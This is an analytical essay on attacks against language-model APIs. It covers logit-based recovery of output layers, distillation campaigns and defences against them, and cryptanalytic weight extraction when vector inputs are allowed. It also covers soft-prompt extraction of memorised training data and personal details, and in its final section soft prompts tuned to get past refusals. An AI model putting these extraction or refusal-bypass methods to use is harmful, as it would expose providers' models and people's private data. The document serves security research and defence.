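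It is debatable how useful the final layer is to an attacker. In a model with 8 billion weights, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000, the output matrix contains about 524 million numbers, or 6.5 per cent of the total. It can't generate text without the layers that produce h, and the method can't recover those layers because they are not linear. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the final layer, but worried that it could help later attacks. Finlayson and colleagues thought the benefits outweighed the harms. The subspace acts as a signature, so customers could check which model an API is serving, or notice that the provider has changed it without notice. In one test, an output from a training checkpoint of Pythia 70M, a small open model, fitted that checkpoint's subspace but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it.

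### How providers changed their APIs

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. After a 90-day disclosure period, Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. According to the researchers' blog post, both companies limited queries that combine logprobs with logit bias. The researchers estimated that this made the attack about ten times more expensive, but it was still possible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

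The researchers had suggested other defences, each with a drawback. A provider could remove logit bias, but some developers use it to control what a model writes. Replacing it with a list of banned tokens would preserve some of that control. Adding noise to the logits would obscure the subspace but make the outputs somewhat less useful to honest users. A provider could also pad the final layer with extra random dimensions, and the researchers used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024. Padding would mislead an attacker about the width but would not hide that the outputs have a hidden structure. Finlayson and colleagues likewise concluded that removing logit bias would work, because nobody then knew how to recover full outputs without it.

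OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference, which lists GPT-6 models, still describes logit bias and an option to return logprobs for up to 20 tokens. It warns that support varies by model, particularly for reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users quote an error message that logprobs "are not supported with reasoning models". They did receive logprobs from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although requests for two or more alternatives per position often failed. These models can answer without reasoning first, which is the default for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*.

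OpenAI's strongest models no longer have that option. According to the company's guide to reasoning models, requests to turn reasoning off fail on GPT-6 Astra and both GPT-6.2 models. EvoLink, a vendor, lists logprobs among the settings that GPT-6 Astra does not accept. Customers of these models therefore probably get only text, as Anthropic's customers do. Google is the main exception, since its Gemini API has settings for returning logprobs.

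### Finding the width with a single logprob

In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked what an attacker could learn without logit bias or a list of top tokens. Their attack, NightVision, uses only the sampled token and its logprob. Each response fills in one cell of a table like the one for the five-token model. To compare prompts, the attacker needs the same tokens to appear under each prompt, and the number of shared tokens must exceed the hidden width. Three shared tokens would be enough for the toy model, but a real model requires thousands, so the attacker has to send each prompt many times, up to a million in the tests.

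Across 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23 per cent on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10 per cent for twelve. The attack needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as Carlini and colleagues' attack would have used. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the median budget of 4 × 10¹¹ tokens would cost $400,000, which is very expensive for an approximate width. Ellis and colleagues also used response times to estimate the number of layers and parameters, with average errors of around 50 per cent for models above 3 billion parameters.

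Logprobs can also reveal details of a model's arithmetic. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues inferred the number format of a model's logits. They searched for a constant that, when added to all 20 logprobs, produced values that a given format can represent. They concluded that GPT-4 used 32-bit logits while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used bfloat16. The number format is a smaller disclosure than the output matrix, but an attacker can get it from a single API call.

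### What vector prompts would add

The method of Carlini and colleagues needs enough different prompts for the final hidden vectors to span all d dimensions, and random prompts achieved this. When Finlayson and colleagues tested their method on open models, each prompt was a single token. A vector prompt could produce other hidden vectors, but the logits would still lie in the same d-dimensional subspace, which text prompts already reveal in full. The attack uses most of its queries to recover the logits for each prompt, and the number needed depends on what the API returns and whether it permits a logit bias. Yang and colleagues are therefore right that the form of the input makes no real difference to this attack.

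NightVision partly qualifies this, because the choice of prompt strongly affects the resources the attack needs. Ellis and colleagues needed prompts that gave many next tokens a reasonable probability, since otherwise the model keeps returning the same few. Raising the temperature was usually not enough. An automated search found suitable prompts among strings of unusual characters, including emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols. All the prompts were text, so the experiments do not measure whether the attack would need more or fewer resources with vector prompts.

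A vector interface would reveal the hidden width more directly, because customers have to send vectors of that length. This is an inference from how models take in vectors, and the papers on extraction do not report it. If it is right, a provider that accepted raw vectors would give every customer a number that OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues to withhold and that NightVision can only estimate. The width is not a weight, and makers of open models routinely publish it, but it gives competitors a clue to a model's size.

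The provider could keep the number private by accepting vectors of another length, m, and multiplying each one on the server by a private matrix with d rows and m columns (a projection). If m were smaller than d, customers could reach only some of the possible inputs. That might not matter much, since black-box tuning already searches a small random subspace. But the provider would have to keep the projection unchanged for as long as customers relied on their saved prompts.

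### Functional copying

Someone who wants a model's abilities can ignore its parameters and train another model to imitate it. The copier sends the target many questions, saves the answers and trains a "student" model to make those answers more probable. With qₙ for a question and aₙ for the target's answer, the training program adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = − Σₙ log p_θ(aₙ | qₙ)

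Functional copying, or distillation, trains a student model to imitate the target model's outputs, and it works with text alone. If the API also returns probabilities, the student can learn from those the target assigned to alternative outputs, so it usually needs fewer examples. The student can have a different width or architecture from the target, and its weights will not match the target's.

Commercial providers already face this on a large scale. According to *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reported coordinated campaigns to reproduce Claude's capabilities, involving more than 16 million API interactions from about 24,000 accounts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) adds that the campaigns concentrated on a few valuable abilities, including reasoning, tool use and coding. That is an average of fewer than 700 interactions per account,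 which helps explain why providers struggle to tell copiers from ordinary customers.

Published weight-extraction attacks on production language models recover at most one layer, whereas functional copying produces a working model, though usually one weaker than the target. Vector prompts would probably add little to functional copying, because the student has to learn to answer text, and vectors written for the target's embedding space would mean nothing to a student with a different one. These papers did not test that, but the campaigns Anthropic described show that text access is already enough to make copying attractive.

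Recent defences try to make a model's answers less useful for training a copy. Caliber adds random noise to the logits that a provider returns to accounts it suspects of copying. The amount of noise depends on the typical gap between the model's two highest logits, so that one setting has a similar effect on different models. A copier could send the same question many times and average the results, which divides the variance of the noise by the number of queries. The provider can prevent this by returning the same noise whenever someone repeats a question.

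In tests, students trained on the noisier answers generally did worse, roughly in line with the setting. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical guarantee covers only recovering the clean logits for a single question. A student learns from many questions, and the minimum number of queries needed to copy a whole model remains an open problem. Their calibration tests on language models used multiple-choice questions, so they offer little evidence about long written answers.

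Diao and colleagues make the answers to different accounts overlap without changing the quality of each answer. Their method samples answers with the same random numbers when different accounts ask similar questions, so a copier with many accounts collects many near-duplicates. Each account still gets independent answers with the usual probabilities. In the simplest version, K accounts making T queries each produce only T different answers instead of K × T. The theoretical limit on the student's error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT), which makes it about seven times larger with 50 accounts.

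When Diao and colleagues applied the full method to mathematics and coding questions, three student models learned less from Qwen3.5, a large open model. The method would not hinder a copier who worked patiently from one account, or whose accounts all asked about different things. It also has to recognise when two questions have similar meanings, so a provider that accepted vector prompts would need a way to do this for inputs that don't correspond to readable text.

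## Recovering weights when inputs can be any real-valued vectors

The attack on the output matrix starts at a model's last layer and works with almost any prompt. Carlini and colleagues contrast it with older attacks that start at the input layer and work upwards. Researchers have used those older attacks to recover every weight of small networks, but only when they could submit any real numbers as input. An attacker could do that through a vector interface but not through a text interface. This research is therefore the strongest published evidence against the claim that vector inputs change nothing, although the largest networks attacked this way are thousands of times smaller than a commercial language model.

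### How slopes reveal weights

A feed-forward network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. Many older networks use ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. A network with two inputs and two such units might compute

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1) + max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3)

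An attacker who can't see this formula submits (1, 1) and gets 6. Submitting (1.001, 1) gives 6.006, so the output rises six times as fast as the first input. Submitting (1, 1.001) gives 5.997, so the slope for the second input is −3. The second unit contributes nothing near (1, 1), because 1 + 1 − 3 is negative, so both slopes come from the first unit. Their ratio, 6 to −3, is the ratio of that unit's weights, 2 to −1.

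At (3, 1) both units are active, and the same measurements give slopes of 7 and −2. Subtracting the earlier slopes leaves 1 and 1, the second unit's weights. The function has a kink between the two points, where the second unit switches on, and the change in slope there comes from that unit alone.

The slopes can't show that the 6 is the product of a 3 outside the brackets and a 2 inside. A network with 6 · max(0, x₁ − x₂/2 + 1/2) as its first term would give the same output for every input, so someone who wants a working copy doesn't need to know the original factors. Papers on weight extraction usually count a network as recovered if only ambiguities of this kind remain.

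A text interface would hinder the first step, because swapping one token for another changes every input value at once. The attacker could still compare outputs, but each difference would mix the contributions of many units.

Rounding also makes the slopes harder to measure. If the toy network returned its answers in bfloat16, where neighbouring values near 6 are 1/32 apart, 6.006 and 5.997 would both round to 6, and both slopes would appear to be zero. A larger step would change the rounded output, but it might cross a kink and blend two different slopes.

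### From ReLU networks to the five barriers

Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker who can obtain the gradients of a two-layer ReLU network can copy it almost bit for bit. Prediction services do not normally return gradients, but Jagielski and colleagues observed in 2020 that an attacker who sees only the outputs can approximate the gradients with finite differences. Carlini and colleagues recount this history and add that several groups then extended the method to deeper ReLU networks, beginning with Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov in 2020.

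Shamir, Canales-Martinez and colleagues (2023) described that 2020 attack as the best then available on deep ReLU networks, after about 30 years of research on versions of the problem. They compared it to a differential chosen-plaintext attack, in which the attacker chooses pairs of messages with a known difference. According to Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), this line of work made it possible to infer all the weights and biases of a ReLU network with a polynomial number of queries and polynomial computing time. Both grow as a fixed power of the network's size rather than exponentially. Researchers have since managed this even for networks that return only a label such as "dog" or "car".

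Language models still looked out of reach in 2024. Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why none of these attacks scaled to production models:

1. The models accept tokens, which makes finite differences intractable.
2. They use activation functions other than ReLU, and smooth functions have no kinks to find.
3. They contain parts that the attacks could not handle. These include attention, layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, and residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output.
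4. They are orders of magnitude larger than any network that researchers had extracted.
5. They return outputs of limited precision.

The papers that followed in 2026 assume the attacker can choose any vectors as input. That assumption removes the first obstacle, and the papers work on the other four.

### One attention head on its own

An attention head compares the last vector in a sequence with every vector in it, gives each a share of its attention, and returns an average weighted by those shares. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, studied one head cut off from the rest of a model. The attacker may submit any sequence of real vectors x₁, …, x_N and receives one exact number:

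f(X) = Σᵢ αᵢ (xᵢ · v), with αᵢ = exp(xᵢᵀ W x_N) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼᵀ W x_N)

The secrets are a d × d matrix W, which determines the shares αᵢ, and a vector v of length d, which turns each input vector into a number. Unless v is zero, the attacker can recover both exactly with on the order of d² queries.

The proof recovers v first and then W. When the input is a single vector x, that vector gets all the attention, so the output is x · v, and d such queries reveal v. When the input is two vectors, the output lies between their two values, and the attacker can use its position to work out how the head divided its attention. That division depends on a single unknown number, which the attacker can then calculate. Each such number gives one linear equation in the entries of W, and d² suitable equations determine W.

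For example, suppose d is 2 and the attacker has already found that v = (1, 2). They send (2, 0) followed by (1, 0), which have values of 2 and 1. If the output is 1.75, the first vector received three quarters of the attention and the second received one quarter. The odds are 3 to 1, so the top-left entry of W must be the logarithm of 3, or about 1.10.

For an isolated head of width d = 4,096, d + d² is about 16.8 million queries. Bhattamishra and colleagues also found a method that needs only on the order of r·d queries in the common case where the head's internal width r is much smaller than d. They proved that an attacker can still estimate the parameters when the answers contain small errors, and even when each answer is only a yes or a no, though under additional assumptions.

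The attacker in this proof must know exactly which vectors enter the head, but does not need to vary them in tiny steps. A customer who sends text to a closed model knows only the token ids, because the embedding matrix is private. If the model accepted vectors, the customer would know the exact inputs and could also vary them more finely than text allows.

The theorem applies to an isolated layer. In a complete language model, earlier layers transform the prompt before it reaches most heads, and later layers transform their output. Bhattamishra and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 work on production models studied a "more challenging and realistic setting", though it recovered more limited information.

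### Several heads at once

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, run several attention heads side by side and add up their outputs. An attacker sees only the total. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that the parameters of several heads are not identifiable in general, because different parameters can produce the same outputs for every input. For instance, if two heads share the same W, the total depends only on the sum of their v vectors, so an attacker can't work out the separate vectors from any number of queries.

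Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, got round this by changing the goal. They merge heads that share the same W, add up their v vectors, and drop any merged head whose sum is zero. They proved that the outputs determine what is left, and gave a method for recovering it. As in the single-head case, the attacker may submit any sequence of real vectors and receives one exact number for the final position. With H heads remaining after the merger, the method takes exactly

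4Hd² − 2H + 1

queries. For 8 heads and a width of 256, that is 2,097,137. The attacker can fix all the queries in advance, without waiting for earlier answers.

That count assumes exact arithmetic on both sides. Kim and Kim also derived conditions under which the error in the recovered parameters is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the answers. This multiple depends on the model and the chosen queries, and a two-head example they constructed shows that no single multiple works for all models. Their program solves the equations using many more digits than ordinary computer arithmetic provides.

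Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) worked on the same problem at around the same time in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models*. They ran their method end to end in finite-precision arithmetic on a model with 6 heads and a width of 8, and recovered its parameters to an accuracy of 2⁻⁵¹, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. The model is very small, with 6 × (64 + 8) = 432 parameters by Kim and Kim's count. Wang's group also extended earlier results on single-head, one-layer transformers to cover feed-forward layers with bias terms, which previous methods could not handle.

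### Feed-forward layers with smooth activations

Besides attention, a transformer has feed-forward layers, which hold a large fraction of its weights and mostly use smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU. These functions are close to ReLU for inputs far from zero but bend gradually near zero, so an attacker cannot look for sharp kinks.

Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) extended weight extraction to a broad class of activation functions that are nearly straight outside a narrow curved region, including GELU, SiLU and the sigmoid. Their attack recovers both weights and biases using higher-order derivatives, which measure how the network's slopes change as its input changes.

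In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026), Munawar Hasan and Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used curvature to attack feed-forward layers in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. The attacker knows the layer's dimensions and activation function, can feed any vector directly into the layer, and sees the full output vector.

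Hasan and Vassilev needed 2d² + 1 queries to measure the curvature around one point, where d is the input width. They report 8,193 queries, which implies a width of 64. A width of 4,096 would require about 33.6 million. From these measurements they recovered the direction of each unit's weights but not their size. They scored the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for directions at right angles.

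The average score was 0.919 for GELU layers and 0.940 for SiLU layers. A cosine of 0.92 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees, so this recovery is less accurate than the near-exact results on small attention models. Hasan and Vassilev were still able to build a substitute layer from the recovered directions, using more queries to fit the remaining parameters. When they replaced the real layer with this copy, the classifier agreed with the original on more than 92 per cent of pictures, and its accuracy was at most 1.24 percentage points lower.

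The 92 per cent is for a classifier in which Hasan and Vassilev replaced one layer and kept the rest of the original, so it is not a result for an entirely reconstructed model.

They also tested two simple defences, rounding the layer's outputs and adding random noise. Both made recovery much worse when the attacker kept the same step size, but when the attacker adjusted it, the average score returned to 0.919 under rounding and 0.908 under noise. A provider who tested a defence against only one version of the attack could easily overestimate how well it works.

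Many recent language models use a gated feed-forward layer, in which one set of units controls how much of another set's output passes through. A common version, SwiGLU, uses the SiLU activation function for the gate. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, recovered the parameters of isolated layers of this kind. Their attacker can submit any vector, sees the whole output vector, and knows the layer's dimensions, activation function and output format. They did not test what happens if any of that knowledge is wrong.

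Shi and Fu also explain that, in a complete transformer, the tokeniser and earlier computations produce the layer's input, and later layers turn its output into the API's answer. They bypass both stages in their experiments. They do not try to produce a chosen input from a prompt or to infer the layer's output from the model's final answer.

### A complete block and small stacks

A language model is mostly a stack of transformer blocks. Each block has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part, with normalisation before each part and a residual connection around each. Extracting a whole block is harder than extracting either part alone, because the attacker cannot observe the parts separately. The feed-forward part receives a vector that already depends on the unknown attention weights, and the block then adds the feed-forward output to that same vector.

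In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (dated December 3, 2026), Zheng, Chen and Dong reported extracting a complete block. The attacker knows the architecture, including the number of heads, all the dimensions and the normalisation constants, but none of the weights. They can submit any sequence of real vectors up to a maximum size, and they see the block's full output vector for the last position. The block has no positional encoding, the mechanism that tells a transformer the order of its inputs.

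The largest block had a width of 256, 8 heads and 1,049,088 parameters. Another, with ReLU in place of SwiGLU, had 788,224 parameters. Zheng and colleagues ran the blocks in four number formats, including two 16-bit formats like those that services commonly use to run language models. They measured how much the recovered block's output differed from the original's on new random inputs and compared the recovered parameters with the true ones.

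| Number format | Largest output error in any run | Largest weight error for one feed-forward unit in the largest ReLU block |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 32-bit | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 0.11 per cent | 1.2 per cent |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 0.82 per cent | 3.1 per cent |

All 72 runs succeeded. The 16-bit results are the most important because, before this paper, it was reasonable to doubt whether anyone could extract a block through the coarse rounding of bfloat16. The errors are much larger than in 64-bit arithmetic, but the copy still reproduces the block's behaviour closely. However, Zheng and colleagues drew the weights at random. Trained weights have patterns that could make recovery easier or harder, and they list trained language models as a target for future work. At the largest size, they also tested only one random block of each type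 and format.

The extraction took between 268,088 and 368,432 queries at that size, or 0.26 to 0.47 per parameter. These ratios understate how much data the extraction used, because each answer contained 256 numbers. For the largest block, the lowest query count returned about 68.6 million numbers, or 65 per parameter.

Zheng and colleagues also describe a method for models with more than one layer, which Lin and colleagues published in November 2026. Lin's group attacked small synthetic transformers with SwiGLU layers, normalisation, residual connections and a positional encoding known to the attacker. The attacker receives the final internal vectors for every position in the sequence. By Zheng's account, the attack recovers a model equivalent to the original. Of the models attacked in these studies, Lin's are the closest to a real language model in their layered structure. However, they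 ran in 128-bit arithmetic, which carries about 34 significant decimal digits, whereas bfloat16 carries two or three. That is far more precision than any commercial service would use.

The field is moving fast. The studies of several attention heads and of gated feed-forward layers appeared in August 2026, and the full-block paper followed less than four months later. Zheng and colleagues' paper is labeled "Substantial AI contribution" under a policy of the International Association for Cryptologic Research. They used language models to help draft and check derivations and to write and debug the solver, so the pace of research may depend on more than how many cryptographers work on it.

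### The five barriers in December 2026

The list from 2024 remains a useful guide, but its items have not aged equally well.

| Barrier in 2024 | Results by December 2026 | Standing for a closed production model |
|---|---|---|
| Models accept only tokens | The 2026 papers assume free choice of vectors | Stands where customers can send only text, and would fall if the provider accepted vector prompts |
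| Activations other than ReLU | Asselineau and colleagues covered a broad class of activations, and Zheng and colleagues extracted blocks with SwiGLU | Weak, since the activation alone no longer prevents extraction |
| Attention, normalisation and residual connections | Zheng and colleagues handled all of them in one block, and Lin and colleagues in small stacks | Partly stands, because deep stacks in ordinary arithmetic remain untested |
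| Far greater size | The largest complete block had about 1.05 million parameters | Stands, since a model with 8 billion weights is about 7,600 times larger |
| Limited-precision outputs | Zheng and colleagues succeeded with 16-bit arithmetic | Partly stands, because their attacker saw whole output vectors and a customer sees tokens or a few logprobs |

Of the five barriers, the provider controls only the first, the token interface, and could remove it by changing its API. Researchers have had to overcome the other four with new mathematics. Companies that run vLLM with prompt vectors turned on have already removed the first barrier. A provider that relies on the token interface for protection would lose that protection by accepting prompt vectors, while other defences are also weakening.

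However, the first barrier may matter little while the others remain. An attacker who has no practical method for recovering a deep model's billions of weights does not gain one by being allowed to input vectors. The published results do not show how much protection the token interface gives on its own, because the attackers in them can choose any vectors from the start. Measuring that protection would require comparing text and vector inputs on the same model.

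### What a vector prompt would not supply

The new results depend on some conditions that the 2024 list leaves out, including the form of the output. In the full-block experiments, the attacker receives the block's output vector, which at a width of 256 is 4,096 bits per answer in a 16-bit format. A customer of a language model that returns only text receives about 17 bits per token. Some APIs add logprobs, but those describe the model's final predictions. Accepting vectors as input would not make a service return anything more.

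The methods in the theoretical papers on attention need less output, only one number per query. But that number must come directly from the attention layer, and the exact recovery theorems assume unlimited precision. These conditions are very different from receiving a token sampled at random from the final output of a deep model.

The attacker also needs to know the architecture. The full-block work assumes that the attacker knows the number of heads, the width of every part and the type of activation. Hasan and Vassilev's study does not cover how to discover the hidden width, the activation or the position of the target layer. Makers of open models publish these details, but the companies behind closed models generally don't. Carlini and colleagues recovered the exact hidden width of several OpenAI models cheaply through the API, but Ellis and colleagues' estimates of the number of layers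 were much rougher. A service that accepted raw vectors would reveal the hidden width but not the other details.

The target's position in the model also matters. A vector prompt passes through dozens of blocks before the model produces an answer. In most of these experiments, though, the attacker sends vectors straight into the layer or block under attack and sees its output. Lin's group is the exception, since its attacker works through several layers, but with small models and very precise outputs.

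The threat models therefore describe access to a component, and none of those above matches a service that takes vector prompts and returns text. Hasan and Vassilev say their kind of access might arise in modular deployments, where a feed-forward layer runs as a separate service, and in split inference, where different machines run different parts of a model and pass internal vectors between them. Either arrangement would expose more than a vector-prompt API, because the outsider would receive internal vectors as well as send them. A company that splits its model this way has more immediate reason to worry about the 2026 results than one that only accepts vector prompts.

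This limits how far the papers count against Yang and colleagues, who argued that the output channel fixes the potential leakage, whatever the inputs. The extraction results show that much also depends on the inputs, because the methods recover a component's weights from its ordinary answers by choosing the right vectors to send. In the theorem for a single attention head, for example, the attacker reads one number at a time, and a well-chosen pair of vectors makes that number reveal an entry of the secret matrix. But the papers do not show that anyone can do the same to a commercial model through its text output, or estimate how many queries that would take.

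### Images as a partly continuous input

The first barrier was never quite complete for models that accept images, because customers can already adjust images in small steps. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers. At 8 bits each, that is about 6.3 million bits, nearly five times as many as in the 20-vector prompt with a hidden width of 4,096. By that measure, a provider that accepts images already accepts a larger and more finely adjustable input than a short vector prompt.

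The steps are also fairly small. The smallest possible change to a colour value is 1/255 of its range, or about 0.4 per cent. That is comparable to the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values near 1, although bfloat16 allows much finer steps close to zero. A service might also resize or compress the picture before it reaches the model, which would blur such small changes.

A customer who submits an image doesn't know which vectors it produces, because the provider keeps the image encoder's weights secret. The customer can alter a pixel and see how the answer changes, but that change depends on both the encoder and the language model. With a vector prompt, the customer directly sets the numbers that enter the first layer. The methods for isolated layers rely on knowing those numbers, so image access is a weaker substitute for vector access than the bit count suggests.

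Hasan and Vassilev's experiments on vision transformers don't show how close image inputs come to vector inputs as a way to extract weights. The targets were image classifiers, but the attack sent chosen vectors to an internal layer and used pictures only to compare the finished classifiers. The answer therefore has to be inferred from how these models work. If images are about as useful as vectors for extracting weights, accepting vector prompts would add less risk for a provider that already accepts images than for one that accepts only text.

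## Drawing out memorised training data with vector prompts

Some attackers want a model's training data rather than its weights. Users can sometimes get a model to repeat memorised text word for word. Researchers have trained vector prompts that make this happen much more often, but they needed the model's weights to do so. Other researchers have extracted nearly complete books from commercial models using only text prompts.

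### How researchers measure extraction

The standard test takes 100 tokens of text from a model's training data and cuts them in half. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens, the prefix, and lets it continue. The extraction succeeds only if the model's next 50 tokens match the real continuation, the suffix, exactly. With pᵢ for the prefix of passage i, sᵢ for its suffix and f(pᵢ) for the model's continuation, the extraction rate over N passages is

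ER = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(pᵢ) = sᵢ]

where the bracket counts as 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Yang, Fok and Thing (2025), in *CoSPED*, give a short example. A model that has memorised the saying would continue "Living without an aim is like" with "sailing without a compass".

The test is strict, because a model that got each token right 99 per cent of the time, independently, would complete all 50 only about 61 per cent of the time. A 50-token match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so it is good evidence of memorisation. But the tester already has half of the passage and knows it was in the training data, which an outsider often would not know.

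Most of the studies below use a public benchmark of about 15,000 passages from the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text. Several families of open models, including GPT-Neo and Pythia, were trained on the Pile, so researchers can check a model's output against the text it was trained on.

### Training vectors to raise the rate

Qin and Eisner (2021), in *Learning How to Ask*, found that learned vectors extracted far more factual knowledge from language models than earlier text prompts had. They tested for facts rather than exact wording. Ozdayi, Peris and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning*, applied the idea to memorised text, and they describe this as the first known effort of its kind.

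Ozdayi and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model's weights and 14,000 passages from its training data. The attacker puts a vector prompt in front of each passage's prefix and trains it by ordinary prompt tuning, with the real suffix as the target. The researchers then tested the tuned prompt on 1,000 other passages. Because the prompt had not been tuned on those passages, it could not simply store their suffixes and had to make the model more likely to recite training data in general.

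A prompt of 100 vectors raised the extraction rate for GPT-Neo 1.3B from 45.0 to 54.3 per cent, and longer prompts added little. The gain was larger when the attacker had a shorter prefix of the passage.

Two later studies raised the rate further, again with full access to the weights. In *Unlocking Memorization in Large Language Models with Dynamic Soft Prompting*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2024) replaced the single fixed prompt with a small network that generates new vectors for each prefix. Yang, Fok and Thing kept a fixed prompt but changed the loss to emphasise tokens the model often gets wrong. They also generated several continuations and chose among them.

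| Study | Model | Rate with no added prompt | Rate with a vector prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozdayi and colleagues | GPT-Neo 125M | 16.9% | 25.8% |
| Ozdayi and colleagues | GPT-Neo 1.3B | 45.0% | 54.3% |
| Yang, Fok and Thing | GPT-Neo 1.3B | 45.0% | 65.2% |
| Wang, Bao and colleagues | GPT-Neo 1.3B | 46.0% | 65.1% |
| Wang, Bao and colleagues | GPT-Neo 2.7B | 54.0% | 70.2% |
| Wang, Bao and colleagues | Pythia 410M | 23.6% | 51.3% |
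| Wang, Bao and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B | 56.1% | 70.2% |
| Wang, Bao and colleagues | StarCoderBase 7B (program code) | 9.1% | 11.0% |

These effects are large for a prompt that doesn't change the model's weights, but they shrink as models grow. In the Pythia family, the gain falls from 27.7 percentage points for the smallest model to 14.1 for the largest. Larger models reproduce more training data without the vectors, which leaves less for the vectors to add. Nobody has published the same test on a model as large as those sold commercially, so it is unclear whether the gain would keep shrinking.

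The vectors account for only part of the 20-point gain in *CoSPED*. A method with no learned prompt, which uses the model's own probabilities to pick the output most likely to be recited training data, reached 51.3 per cent on GPT-Neo 1.3B. The way of choosing tokens also mattered. In one comparison, a vector prompt scored 58.7 per cent when the model always took the most likely next token, and 64.5 per cent when it kept several candidate continuations open at once.

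A longer prefix helped much more than a longer vector prompt. With 20 vectors, Yang, Fok and Thing extracted 55.7 per cent of suffixes from a 50-token prefix and 94.8 per cent from a 150-token prefix. Raising the number of vectors from 20 to 100 added 8.8 percentage points with the 50-token prefix and 0.3 with the 150-token prefix. Someone who already has a long piece of the document can type it into any text API, so vectors would help them little.

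Yang, Fok and Thing also tested their method on Pythia 1.4B, where it reached 51.7 per cent. Wang, Bao and colleagues got 61.7 per cent from the same model, up from 41.6 per cent with no added prompt. This casts doubt on Yang, Fok and Thing's conclusion that Pythia's design makes it more resistant than GPT-Neo. They had to pad the benchmark because Pythia splits text into tokens differently from GPT-Neo, and the padding may have lowered their score.

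Personal details are harder to extract than passages of text. In *ProPILE*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2023) tried to recover people's phone numbers from OPT-1.3B, an open model also trained on the Pile. They gave the model other details about each person, such as a name and an email address. Five handwritten text templates produced the person's exact number in 0.0047 per cent of cases. Twenty vectors, tuned on the records of 128 other people, produced it in 1.3 per cent.

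Kim and colleagues also needed the weights, the gradients and some of the training data. Tuning the vectors raised leakage when they started as the embedding of the word "phone", but not when they started at random or average values. *PII-Scope* (2024) reports 41 runs of this attack with different starting texts. The results varied so much that an attacker would need a separate set of known records to decide how long to train.

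### Using a vector prompt as a defence

A provider can also tune a prompt to make memorised data harder to extract, and put it in front of every customer's input. Ozdayi and colleagues did this with a single vector. When the loss on memorised passages is below a chosen threshold, their training program adjusts the vector to make the correct suffix less likely, and when the loss is above the threshold, it adjusts the vector to make the suffix more likely. The provider can set the threshold to trade privacy against the quality of the model's ordinary predictions.

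At the defence's strictest setting, the extraction rate for GPT-Neo 1.3B fell from 45.0 to 1.0 per cent, but the model's perplexity on other text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, rose by 16.9 per cent. For the 125M model, the extraction rate fell from 16.9 to 0.1 per cent, and perplexity rose by 25.3 per cent. The defence takes little compute because it leaves the weights unchanged.

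Ozdayi and colleagues call this a black-box defence because they assume that the attacker submits ordinary prefixes through an API. They call their attack white-box because it requires the weights and the training loss. They never tested the attack against the defence, since an attacker who has the weights can leave out the provider's vector. A service that accepted vector prompts would face an attacker who can send vectors but cannot see the weights, and neither experiment includes that attacker. If the provider relied on a protective vector, the customer's vectors in the same input might weaken its effect.

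Yang, Fok and Thing propose a defence that edits the weights instead. They changed GPT-Neo 1.3B so that it no longer produced the first token of a memorised suffix. Exact 50-token matches fell from 63.9 per cent to zero, and accuracy on a general language test fell from 27.7 to 26.0 per cent. But a passage does not count as an exact match if its first token is wrong, so the score could reach zero even if the model still held the rest of the text.

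### Refusals and "unlearned" information

Commercial models also protect memorised text by refusing to recite it. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (*Soft Prompt Threats*, 2024) tested whether vectors could get past refusals in open models with about 7 billion parameters. With full access to the weights, they placed vectors after a harmful request and tuned them so that the model would begin its reply by agreeing.

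When Schwinn and colleagues tuned vectors separately for each request, at least one attempt got past the refusal for every request on most models, and for 99.4 per cent or more of requests on Vicuna. They also tuned one set of vectors on a quarter of the requests and tried it on the rest. On Llama 2, this set avoided a refusal in 93.6 per cent of cases, compared with 88.8 per cent after a short fine-tuning run to remove refusals, and needed a quarter of the memory that fine-tuning did. They counted a reply as a success if it contained no stock phrase of refusal, and did not check whether the answer was correct.

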